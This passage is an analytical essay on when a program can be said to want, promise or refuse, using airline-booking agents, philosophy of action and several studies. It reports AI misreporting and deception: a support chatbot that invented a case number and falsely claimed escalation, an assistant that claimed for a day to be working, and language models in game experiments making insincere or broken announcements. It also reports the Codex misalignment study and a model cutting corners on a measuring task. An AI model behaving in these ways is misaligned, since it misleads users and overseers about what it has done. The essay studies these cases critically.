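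To separate the two, an observer has to change the situation. One way is to remove the obstacle: if a program wanted to sell the seat and only a rule prevented it, it should sell once the airline drops the rule. Another is to see whether the program looks for a permitted alternative, as the dog looks for another way past the door. It might suggest a later flight that the rule allows, or explain which document would make the sale possible. McCarthy mentions that the philosopher David Armstrong wanted to include something like this in the definition of intention. Armstrong thought an intention should work partly like a servomechanism, a device that keeps correcting itself until it reaches its target, so that the agent is committed to acting "one way or another".

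Both tests can mislead. A program that wants to help may still do nothing after the obstacle has gone, because many agents act only when someone writes to them. A program may also sell the seat, or suggest a later flight, because it wants the revenue. The cleanest test is therefore a choice that doesn't affect the rival goal. If two seats bring in the same profit and only one suits the traveller, only a program that wants to please the traveller has a reason to prefer that seat, and even a weak wish will be enough to make it do so.

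### Measuring how much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure drive separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

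"Actual" is the model's average score on a whole task, and "random" is the average score from random choices. "Predicted" is the score the model would get if it made full use of the abilities it showed on the parts of the task. A result of 1 means the model made full use of those abilities, so even a weak model can get a 1. A result of 0 means the model did no better than chance.

The tasks involved three, four or five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of about a tenth of the block's height. In another, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it had to build those towers by issuing commands, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions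 with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined the other three.

To predict how tall a tower each model could build, the researchers first had it estimate one block's height as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors drawn from this record to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 cm. If a model could average 17 cm given its measuring errors, but its towers actually average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

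Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build a tower than when it only had to measure. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each of them. All eight have since been superseded, so the method now matters more than the ranking.

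The researchers interpret the shortfall as unwillingness, but it could also be an inability they didn't measure. They considered two possible inabilities. The first is that a model might not see how the parts fit together. In the logs, however, the models nearly always had the right idea, though on three of the tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The second is that a model might do worse as the conversation gets longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when left to do the whole task alone.

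This makes length an unlikely explanation in most cases, but a different inability could still be the cause. The researchers told the model to estimate one block and then the next, so it didn't have to decide what to work on. A model working alone has to judge how much accuracy the tower requires and when to stop measuring. It could be bad at this without lacking drive, like a student who knows the material but runs out of time on an exam because he can't pace himself.

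The effect of encouragement counts somewhat against this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, though neither instruction contains information about how to measure blocks. But the encouragement may also indicate how much precision the user expects, and even with it the model scored well below what was predicted.

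Everitt and colleagues also point out that they measure drive only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model with a low score could therefore want a tall tower but want a short conversation more, and the score doesn't distinguish this from not wanting the tower at all. The score could also be too high, since a model that makes little effort on the parts of the task will seem less able than it is.

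Another experiment shows how easily inability can be mistaken for lack of drive. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move towards a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. They trained a probe to read a map of the grid from the model's internal state, and compared each move with the best one on this map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map read from the model's internal state. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model wasn't trying to reach the goal, when it may have been heading for where its map placed the goal.

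The figure fell to 37.4% in the most maze-like grids, which leaves many errors unexplained. The probe also identified only about 70% of the cells correctly. And when the researchers altered the model's internal state to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. So it isn't certain that the decoded map guides the model. Similarly, a booking agent that doesn't offer a permitted alternative may not have realised that there was one.

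### Weakness of will

In one run by Everitt and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. It then wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block but would go ahead for now. It built a poor pair of towers. In a person, this would look like weakness of will, which is different from lacking a want or having one that is overridden.

"How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (Donald Davidson, 1970) gives the standard account of weakness of will. A weak-willed person intentionally does one thing while judging that, all things considered, something else would be better and believing that she is free to do it. This is hard to reconcile with the principle of rationality, and also with McCarthy's theory of free action, in which a belief of the form "I should do X now" sets off the action. A program designed to score its options and carry out the best one can't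 be weak-willed in Davidson's sense, because carrying out the second best would be a bug.

A language model's action can differ from its assessment, as it did in the button-pressing games. But the sentence about taking more measurements may not have been the model's judgement all things considered. The model immediately wrote that it would proceed, and that may have been its real judgement.

Richard Holton's account, from "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999), suits software better. For Holton, weakness of will means giving up a resolution too readily, typically one the person made in order to withstand the very inclination that defeats it. A program needs only a stored plan and a tendency to drop it without any new reason, and an agent that writes out its plans can have both. This description also makes a prediction of its own:

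| What the observer does | Overridden want | No want | Weak will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the rule or satisfies the rival goal | The program books | No booking | Probably no difference |
| Leaves a permitted alternative open | The program offers it | The program ignores it | The program may begin on it, then drop it |
| Reminds the program of its plan | No difference | No plan to recall | The program books |

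Calling the program weak-willed is useful to an engineer if a reminder reliably works, because it suggests a fix, such as repeating the plan before each step. Otherwise, the failure is better described as a bug.

### Whose want does a rule express?

When a rule blocks the sale, the airline presumably wants the rule enforced, perhaps because it protects higher fares. The company that built the agent wants it to follow whatever policy an airline supplies. Whether the agent itself wants anything here depends on where the rule is.

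McCarthy calls an action free, relative to a theory of the machine's beliefs, if changing the belief "I should do X now" to "I shouldn't do X now" would have prevented it. We can reverse this test for a sale that didn't happen. If code outside the model blocks the booking command, changing the model's belief from "I shouldn't sell" to "I should sell" makes no difference, so the block doesn't come from the model. If the rule is only in the policy text, the same change would produce a sale, so the model's own goals are part of the reason there wasn't one. But the goal may just be to follow the airline's instructions. A clerk may likewise enforce a rule she finds silly because that is her job, and she is still the one refusing even though the rule isn't hers.

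A rule can be the system's own even if someone else put it there, just as people get many of their wants from parents and employers. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude to it. An addict who hates his craving acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on, and the craving is in a sense not his. McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines rarely had beliefs about their beliefs, so few of them could have met a condition like Frankfurt's. A present-day model can write that it endorses a rule, but writing this doesn't establish that it does.

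A more practical test is whether a rule still shapes the system's choices after someone deletes it from the instructions, and in cases its wording doesn't cover. The more it does, the more the rule is the system's own. A ban on changing basic economy tickets would almost certainly fail, because only the instructions give the agent a reason to follow it. A reluctance to write hate speech might pass, because training has instilled it across many situations.

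Training can also produce wants that nobody asked for. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some of their grids and told the model what keys were for, but left out the door, so the key was useless. The model still collected it in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves in these grids, but 75% of them took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If this attraction counts as a want, it is the model's, because the person who wrote the prompt didn't want the key collected and the developer probably didn't either.

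### What each of the six programs wants

We can tell that the program whose connection was cut wanted to book the seat because it sent the command. If it also tries again or passes the traveller to a clerk, the evidence is stronger. When the flight is full, the program can't book a seat, so the missing ticket doesn't show whether it wanted to help. The observer has to see whether it looks for another flight or offers to watch for a cancellation.

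The program that misread the request wants to help, but it doesn't want to book the seat now. This is consistent, because its goal is to give the traveller whatever the traveller wants, and it is wrong about what that is. A correction should be enough to make it book. If the program keeps watching the fare after a clear correction, either it has another goal or it isn't using what the traveller tells it.

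In the rule variant, the rule overrides the program's desire to help if the program would sell without the rule and offers whatever the rule allows while it is in force. A program that only recites the policy may still want to help but not know of any alternative, so an observer should point one out before concluding that the program doesn't want to help.

A rival goal is the hardest case to judge. A program that prefers to sell the expensive seat may still have a weaker wish to please the traveller, or it may have no such wish. Selling the cheap seat once the expensive one has gone doesn't settle the question, since a small profit is better than none. The observer should offer the program two equally profitable seats, or ask for something that helps the traveller but earns nothing, such as a warning that the connection is tight. If the program helps only when it makes a profit, then like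 the genie, it knows what the traveller wants and doesn't care.

A conventional program that prints "I'll book it" but contains no booking call doesn't want to book anything, because no change in its situation would lead it to try. If a language-model agent makes the same promise and the customer leaves before its next turn, we can't tell from the transcript alone whether it wanted to make the booking. An engineer can restore the conversation, give the agent the turn it missed and see whether it calls the booking tool.

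## What a program's promise commits it to

An engineer who restores the conversation can find out what the program would have done next. Whatever the engineer finds, the traveller has a complaint, because the program wrote "I'll book it" and the traveller stopped looking for other flights. Between people, words like these commit the speaker to a future action, and not doing it is a fault. A program's words may create the same kind of commitment, but then it isn't obvious who is at fault.

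### What makes words a promise

J. L. Austin, who described the golfer's missed putt, also began the modern study of promising. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he pointed out that people use some sentences to do something, not to describe it. Someone who says "I promise to come" makes a promise by saying those words. Philosophers call promising, ordering, asking and the like speech acts. Austin noticed that a speech act can fail to happen, or can happen but be defective. If a passer-by with no authority pronounces a couple married, they are still single. But a man who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still promised, and his creditor can hold him to it.

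In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle set out conditions for a sincere promise. The main ones apply to "I'll book it" as follows:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Future act | The words are about something the speaker will do |
| Preference | The traveller would rather have the seat booked, and the speaker believes this |
| Not obvious | It isn't already clear to both that the speaker would book it anyway |
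| Intention | The speaker intends to book it |
| Obligation | The speaker intends the words to create an obligation to book it |

Searle thought that anyone who intends to do something must believe it is possible, so he didn't list ability as a separate condition. On this view, a clerk who doesn't know a flight is full can sincerely promise a seat on it. For insincere promises, he weakened the condition on intention so that the speaker only has to take responsibility for intending to act.

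Given the accounts of knowing and wanting above, a booking program can plausibly meet most of these conditions, but the condition on obligation is much harder to meet. A program that searches for seats and retries after errors behaves as if it has the goal of booking. Nothing in that behaviour suggests that it also aims to put itself under an obligation.

"I'll book it" doesn't contain the word "promise", and Austin observed that a sentence like "I shall be there" may be a promise, a statement of intention or a prediction. A forecaster who wrongly said it would rain can simply correct the forecast, but a friend who said she would book a seat can't put matters right by saying she no longer expects to. Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but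 if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. A promise is like the shopping list, while "I've booked it" is like the detective's list and is true or false as soon as the program writes it.

### How promises fail

A promise isn't itself true or false, but it often implies a statement that is. A promise of a seat, for example, implies that the seat exists. A promise is insincere if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it, and broken if the speaker could still keep it but doesn't. Events overtake a promise when they make it impossible to keep through no fault of the speaker's. A promise is empty if nothing behind it could lead to the act. This differs from insincerity because an insincere speaker could at least have meant the words.

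| Variant | How the promise fails |
|---|---|
| Full flight | Overtaken by events if the last seat sold afterwards; if the flight was already full, the words falsely implied that there was a seat |
| Cut line | Overtaken by events, unless the program could have retried and didn't |
| Misread request | Kept as the program understood it, but not as the traveller did |
| Rule | Insincere if the program had already decided to apply the rule; broken if it applied the rule later |
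| Rival goal | Insincere if the expensive fare already mattered more; broken if it came to matter more afterwards |
| Empty promise | Empty in a program with no booking call; in an agent that lost its customer, unfulfilled for lack of another turn |

People who can't keep a promise usually still owe a warning. The program with the cut line has an excuse for the missing ticket, but a weaker one for leaving the traveller to find out at the airport. In the rule variant, the excuse depends on what information the program had. An agent that reads the airline's policy on every turn and still promises a sale the policy forbids can hardly claim the rule was unforeseen.

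The misread request raises an old question about whose understanding counts. William Paley, an eighteenth-century moralist, told of a commander who promised a garrison that no blood would be shed if it surrendered, and then buried the soldiers alive. Paley concluded that a promise binds the speaker to what he believed the hearer understood by it. Under this rule the commander broke his promise, but a program that honestly thought the traveller wanted to wait for a lower fare is excused. The program is not excused if its promise means what a reasonable traveller would have understood. This second rule suits a business better, because customers can't inspect what a program believed.

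### Elephant 2000

*Elephant 2000* (McCarthy, 1990) proposes a programming language in which a program is correct only if it keeps its promises. McCarthy intended the language for programs that deal with people or with other organisations' programs. Their inputs and outputs would be speech acts that the language labels as questions, answers, offers, acceptances, requests, permissions or promises.

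His example is an airline reservation program. A reservation in this program is a commitment to admit a certain passenger to a certain flight, and a handful of rules do all the work:

| Situation | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Someone requests a reservation and the flight isn't full | It makes a commitment to admit that passenger |
| Someone asks whether a passenger has a reservation | It answers according to whether the commitment exists |
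| Someone asks to cancel | It cancels the commitment |
| The flight is leaving and a passenger asks to board | It admits the passenger if the commitment exists |

The flight is full when the number of outstanding commitments equals the number of seats. Suppose a plane has two seats and Ann and Bob have reserved them. If Cara asks for a seat, the program turns her down, although the plane is empty, because it has already committed both seats. If Bob then cancels, one commitment remains and Cara can have the other seat. When the flight leaves, the program must admit Ann and Cara but not Bob.

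The program can refer directly to its own past, so a passenger has a reservation if he has made one and hasn't cancelled it. The programmer therefore doesn't have to design a table of reservations. A compiler might well build one, but the program's meaning doesn't depend on how the compiler keeps track of reservations.

Programmers ordinarily judge a program by whether it produces the right output for each input. McCarthy added that its answers should be truthful and responsive and that it should keep its promises. He thought software could automatically generate these requirements, as sentences of logic, from the text of the program. For the airline, one requirement would be roughly that if the program has committed to admit a passenger and nobody has cancelled the commitment, it admits that passenger at departure. By this standard, a program that prints "I'll book it" and does nothing would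 contain an error even if it ran exactly as its programmer wrote it, and a checker could find that error before it affected any traveller.

The rules don't allow overbooking. An airline that sells 105 reservations on a 100-seat plane can't keep all its commitments if everyone turns up. It could change its commitment, for instance to a seat or compensation, and the program could then be correct again. But many passengers would have a different promise from the one they thought they had.

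McCarthy also separated how a program handles its inputs and outputs from what it accomplishes in the world. He related this to Austin's distinction between what someone does in speaking, such as promising, and what she brings about by speaking, such as reassuring the hearer. A program may handle every request correctly and send the right booking command, but the passenger may still be unable to fly because a cable has failed. Proving that a passenger with a reservation will fly requires assumptions about cables, gate staff and aircraft, as well as about the program.

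Some commitments are internal to the program, such as a plan to try the database again in ten minutes. If the program drops this plan without telling anyone, it has wronged nobody, though it may have a bug. Other commitments bind the organisation. McCarthy wrote that programs that do business assume obligations on behalf of their owners in exchange for obligations that others assume. Whether a particular message binds the airline therefore depends on the law and on the airline's arrangements with its customers, which an engineer can't determine from the code.

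McCarthy held that some of the speech acts programs perform are genuine. This is easy to accept for a reservation, because once the airline's system accepts a request, the passenger has a reservation without a human clerk confirming it. His account also requires much less of the machine than Searle's, since it replaces the speaker's intention to be bound with a requirement on what the program does later. He stressed the uses of his language, Elephant, that need no artificial intelligence. However, his account barely addresses sincerity. An Elephant program with a fault in its boarding rule makes the same promise as a correct one.

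### Who owes the seat

A critic could object that nothing can owe someone a seat unless it can be held to account. A person who breaks a promise may have to apologise or pay compensation, and may lose her friends' trust. A program has no money and can't lose anything it values, so on this view it owes nothing, and "I'll book it" at most resembles a promise.

McCarthy would reply that the owner owes the seat. Even a human clerk who says "we'll get you on that flight" doesn't normally owe the seat herself. Commerce has worked this way with much simpler machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court had to decide when a driver makes a contract with an automatic car park. Lord Denning, one of the judges, held that the owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money. The driver has a claim against the owner, and nobody needs to ask what the machine intended.

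The reply answers the objection about accountability, but it means that the airline has the obligation while any intention is in the program. A person who makes a promise usually has both, so people seldom need to separate them.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns an airline's responsibility for what its chatbot tells customers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares and that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that the policy didn't apply after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction six days after the conversation.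 Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to apply the fare retroactively.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, he found, and the airline was responsible for all of the website. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (Two slips of ten dollars in his addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

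The ground was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. None of this requires that anyone promised or intended to refund the fare. The damages were the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. The airline would have paid about the same had it honoured the chatbot's words, but it owed the damages because those words were inaccurate information.

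The Civil Resolution Tribunal never described the chatbot as having "promised a discount", a phrase from a *Washington Post* headline that Business Law Today cites. The chatbot explained the airline's policy and told Moffatt which form to fill in, but it didn't mention any future act of its own. Rivers added that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. The same reasoning would make an airline liable for a misprinted notice, which has no intentions, so the decision isn't evidence of whether a chatbot has any.

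The case's legal reach is also limited because, as Business Law Today points out, the tribunal is not a court. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls the case an incremental development of law that previously dealt with people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. Language-model agents are less predictable than those tools, but that doesn't seem to reduce the airline's responsibility.

### An invented case number

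Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos about the outdoors, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name to get paid. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported in 2026 that he spent days asking Facebook's support chatbot for help without making progress. When he asked whether it was really escalating his problem, it said that it was, told him he should soon hear from a human agent, and gave him a case number. He later asked whether it had misled him about creating a support ticket. It answered "Yeah, kinda" and said that it had made up the number and created no ticket.

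Very little of this was a promise in Searle's sense. "I'm actually escalating it" is a report, and "you should get a response soon" is a prediction about what somebody else will do. The case number was more persuasive than either, because people assume that a case number has a record behind it. If the chatbot's later account is right, it had no way to get a human to reply, and the exchange belongs with the empty promises.

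But that account is weak evidence, because Fisk Bennett's question already contained the accusation and language models often agree with what a user suggests. Meta, which owns Facebook, could have checked its records for a ticket, but it didn't respond to the station's requests for comment. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, explained that developers build chatbots to satisfy users, so a fake number that satisfies them is a valid solution by the measure the system is optimising. Her explanation fits the case well, but she was describing chatbots in general and didn't report examining this one.

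Other chatbots claim to be busy. In a 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, the writer describes a friend who asked an assistant to transcribe a recording of a meeting. For a full day it kept telling him it was "still working on it", but it never produced a transcript in that time. Another assistant did the job in five minutes. The columnist thought the first one probably wasn't working on anything, which is likely but is a guess about someone else's conversation.

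The same words, "I'm still working on it," can be true of another system if it has a job in progress. OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, a guide for developers, describes how a model can start a slow job and continue with other parts of a request before the result arrives. The developer's application runs the job and must send the result back to the model in a later request. OpenAI also offers a background mode, in which the model generates its response while the user does something else. Without such a job, a chatbot that has finished its message does nothing until someone writes to it again.

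In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to be forthright about their capabilities and actions, and not to mislead users, whether through intentionally untrue statements or by withholding important information. A chatbot that offers to work overnight when it can't would break the requirement to be forthright, even if nobody could show that it intended to deceive. In one of the document's examples, the favoured reply begins "I'll get right on it!" but then sets out a plan and asks the user to approve it before the work starts, so the opening commits the model to less than it seems to.

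A developer who builds on OpenAI's model can override the rule against lying with an explicit instruction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists some protections for users that a business deploying the model can't remove. Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. If it helps with only part of a task, it should say so. In the reservation case, a program that followed these rules might still decline the sale, but the traveller would know to try another airline.

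### Agents that announce a move and make another

Experiments with games can test whether a model keeps its word when it would gain by breaking it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine language models play six games in groups of three to five. In each game the model was told what it and the other players had publicly announced, then chose its real move in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when it would benefit the model without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit the model but harm the group.

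The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make their own promises, so that every model would face the same choices. They told each model "You publicly announced" a certain move, and instructed it to maximise its payout. They argue that a model which deviates from an assigned commitment would probably deviate from its own, but a person may well feel less bound by a promise that somebody else made for her. Another model judged the written reasons for 20,428 departures from the announced moves and found that most showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Since the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, the models' failure to mention the announcement is weak evidence that it played no part in their decisions.

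In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models choose their own words. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move, with both its plan and its announcement still visible to it. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

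One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, shows why an agent might break its word. Five diners split a bill equally. The expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while the cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if all five order the cheap dish, but only $2 if all order the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra $6, so she gains $3.80 by switching, whatever the others do. She does best if she persuades the others to order the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one herself.

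The three models in the experiment behaved very differently from game to game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link the whole group's reward depends on its least hard-working member, so misleading the others gains an agent little. The figures count against describing any of these models as honest or dishonest in general. (The paper's own summary gives 0% to 98.6% as the range of a single model, but those are the extremes of two different ones.)

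The private plans help to distinguish insincere announcements from broken ones. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had already planned more than 90% of its departures from what it announced. It announced one order while planning another, which is insincere by the definitions above. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses heavily unless somebody accepts a small loss, it had planned only 4.5% of its departures. It usually announced what it planned to do and then did something else after hearing the others, which counts as breaking its word.

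Both descriptions take the plans at face value, but Shi and colleagues warn that a plan is text the model generated and may not reflect the process that produced its move. The planning prompt also has separate items for the intended action and the public announcement, which makes it easy for the model to give two different answers. Finally, the model is instructed to maximise its outcome, so the rates can't be applied to an airline's booking agent, which is instructed to serve the customer.

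Not every broken announcement was a broken promise either. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one in 98.4% of cases. Each agent earned an average of $2.99 a round, close to the best the group could do. No diner wants the others to order the expensive dish, so these announcements don't meet Searle's condition on preference, and the other diners had no reason to complain when an agent ordered the cheap dish instead.

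In the groups that mixed Claude and GPT, agents of both kinds mostly announced the cheap dish in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they all announced the expensive dish and ordered it. As their announcements became reliable, their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned the same $2 a round. They had corrected their announcements as someone corrects a forecast, rather than changing their orders to match what they had announced, as someone keeping a promise would.

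### What a promise is evidence of

Reliability alone doesn't show that a system's words commit it to anything. An engineer could test whether a booking agent's promise affects what it does by taking a conversation that contains "I'll book it", replacing that sentence with a neutral one such as "Thank you for the details", and letting the agent continue from each version many times. If it calls the booking tool 90 times in 100 after the promise and 60 times in 100 after the neutral sentence, the promise makes booking more likely. If the two rates are the same, the promise makes no difference to how often the agent books.

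There is reason to expect a promise to affect what many agents do later, because it stays in the conversation that the model reads on its next turn. In the maze model that Okcu and colleagues tested, adding one sentence to the reasoning often changed the model's move. For an agent like this, "I'll book it" resembles a plan that someone writes down and then consults. It is good evidence of an intention, in the limited sense of a standing goal that guides what the system does next. The evidence is weaker if the agent easily abandons its written plans, and the traveller can't learn from it whether a seat exists.

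In an Elephant program, the promise is a commitment that the boarding rule later looks up, so the language itself connects the two. In most conventional programs, deleting the message would not affect the ticket. The message may still predict a ticket if the programmer put it next to a working booking command, but on its own it is little evidence that the program intends anything. The airline may still owe the traveller a seat.

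## Telling a refusal from an inability

A traveller who knows the airline owes her a seat still has to decide what to do next. If the program can't book the flight, she should look for another way to get to Boston, but if it won't, she might do better to argue, pay more or ask for a manager.

### Not doing what one can do

In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished forbearing from merely not doing. Nobody forbears to change the weather. As he explains in the next chapter, *The Logic of Action*, forbearing makes sense only when the agent can do the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this into a definition of refraining:

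*a* refrains from bringing about *p* if and only if *a* is able to bring about *p* and does not bring about *p*.

"The program didn't book the seat" can mean two things. It may mean only that the program made no booking, for whatever reason, which von Wright called the external negation of the act. Or it may mean that the program could have booked the seat but didn't, which he called the internal negation. The missing ticket establishes the external negation in all six variants, but McCarthy's "won't" requires the internal one.

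Ability in this sense includes having an opportunity. Von Wright points out that one can't open an open door, and that if a spring pulls a door open whenever it closes, there is no such act as opening it. Similarly, if an airline's computers automatically move passengers from a cancelled flight to the next one, a separate booking program has no opportunity to make that change or to refrain from making it.

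The traveller is complaining about refusal, which is narrower than forbearance. If ability is defined by position, even a switched-off computer with a working line forbears to sell seats. A system refuses when it forbears in answer to a request because of something in how it selects its actions. A switched-off computer selects nothing, so it doesn't refuse. A waiter who mishears "coffee" and brings tea has forborne to bring coffee, since he could have brought it, but he hasn't refused to. Likewise, the program that misread the request forbore to do what was asked but didn't refuse.

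In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy calls an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. An engineer can use this test to find out why a ticket is missing, but has to ask about the result as well as the output. If the program had intended to sell the seat, would it have sent the booking command, and would the traveller then have had a ticket? When the program has a rival goal, the answer to both questions is yes. When the line is cut, the program did intend to sell the seat and did send the command, so its intentions don't explain the missing ticket.

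McCarthy was also tempted to say that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise, but he made this one axiom about intending instead of a definition. By the same standard, a program intends not to book a seat if it believes that it won't book one and that it could. Suppose its table of seats is out of date and lists the flight as full when two seats are free. The program can sell a seat but doesn't, because it wrongly believes that it can't. It hasn't decided against selling, and correcting the table should lead it to sell a ticket.

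### The Codex definition

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI trained on public code from the website GitHub. A programmer wants working code, but training had taught Codex to continue a file the way such files usually continue. If the file contains mistakes, more mistakes may be a very likely continuation. Codex could then write bad code even when it was able to write good code.

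In an appendix, Chen and colleagues set out when they would call a model misaligned with its user's intent. It is enough that the model outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and that the model is capable of both of the following:

- outputting A instead
- distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B

They also give two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to count as capable of a task X. The first is that someone can get the model to do X with a better prompt, further training on far less data than its original training, changes to its internals, or another technique that draws on abilities it already has. The second is that researchers know the model has to do X to do another task Y, and observe that it can do Y.

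Chen and colleagues tested Codex by writing solutions to 30 programming problems, each with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then gave the model 158 problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones or none. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little. They concluded that Codex was misaligned, since its results after good examples showed that it could do better.

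"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" considers the objection that the buggy examples might have confused Codex so much that it could no longer write good code, which would make the failure an inability. The paper says this is unlikely to matter much, because Codex had seen plenty of poor code in training and the bugs were of common kinds. The argument that Codex could distinguish a user who wants correct code from one who doesn't is weaker. It assumes that a little further training would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code, but the paper doesn't report doing this training.

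The conditions for capability also don't include a minimum success rate. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts when only one had to pass. On one of the paper's sample problems, a version of Codex had a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, which would give it about a 39% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts. Few people would say that it could solve the problem and was holding back.

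One of several objections raised online to the definition is that an outside observer can never know that Y requires X. For example, an agent that always books the cheapest flight seems to need to be able to sort fares by price, but it may compute a larger result that implies the order without being able to produce the order separately. To use this condition, a researcher would need to know a good deal about how the model works internally.

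Another objection is that a model may use an ability in planning but be unable to express it. People have knowledge like this, which guides what they do although they can't put it into words. If the part of a model that solves X affects its plans but not its answers, even a better prompt or a little training may not get it to output X. Failing to draw out an ability is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the model lacks it. This matters more to someone worried about what a model might plan than to the traveller, because "it can give it to me" is about a ticket, and an ability that never reaches the output won't produce one.

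A further objection is that a user's preference usually holds only if everything else is equal. A programmer prefers correct code but may also want it short and easy to read, and a traveller who asks for the cheapest seat may not want to change planes twice. A model that does badly by one measure may therefore have done well overall. A single example also can't establish that a model can tell two kinds of user apart, because a model that guesses what the user wants will often be right by chance.

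The definition also covers more than refusals. A model that misread the traveller but could have understood her may count as misaligned, because the definition requires only that it was capable of telling the difference. An agent that correctly applies an airline's rule counts as misaligned with the traveller, who would prefer a ticket, even though it does what the airline wants. In both cases the definition identifies a gap between what the model can do and what it does, but not the cause of that gap.

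### One change at a time

The most direct way to find the cause is to change one thing and see whether a ticket appears.

| Variant | Single change that would produce a ticket | What the missing ticket was |
|---|---|---|
| Full flight | A seat becomes free | Inability |
| Cut line | Someone repairs the connection | Inability, after an attempt |
| Misread request | The traveller makes the request clearer | A misunderstanding |
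| Rule | The airline lifts the rule | Refusal if the program applies the rule, inability if separate code blocks the sale |
| Rival goal | An engineer changes the goal | Refusal |
| Empty promise | A programmer adds a booking step | Inability, if the program had no such step |

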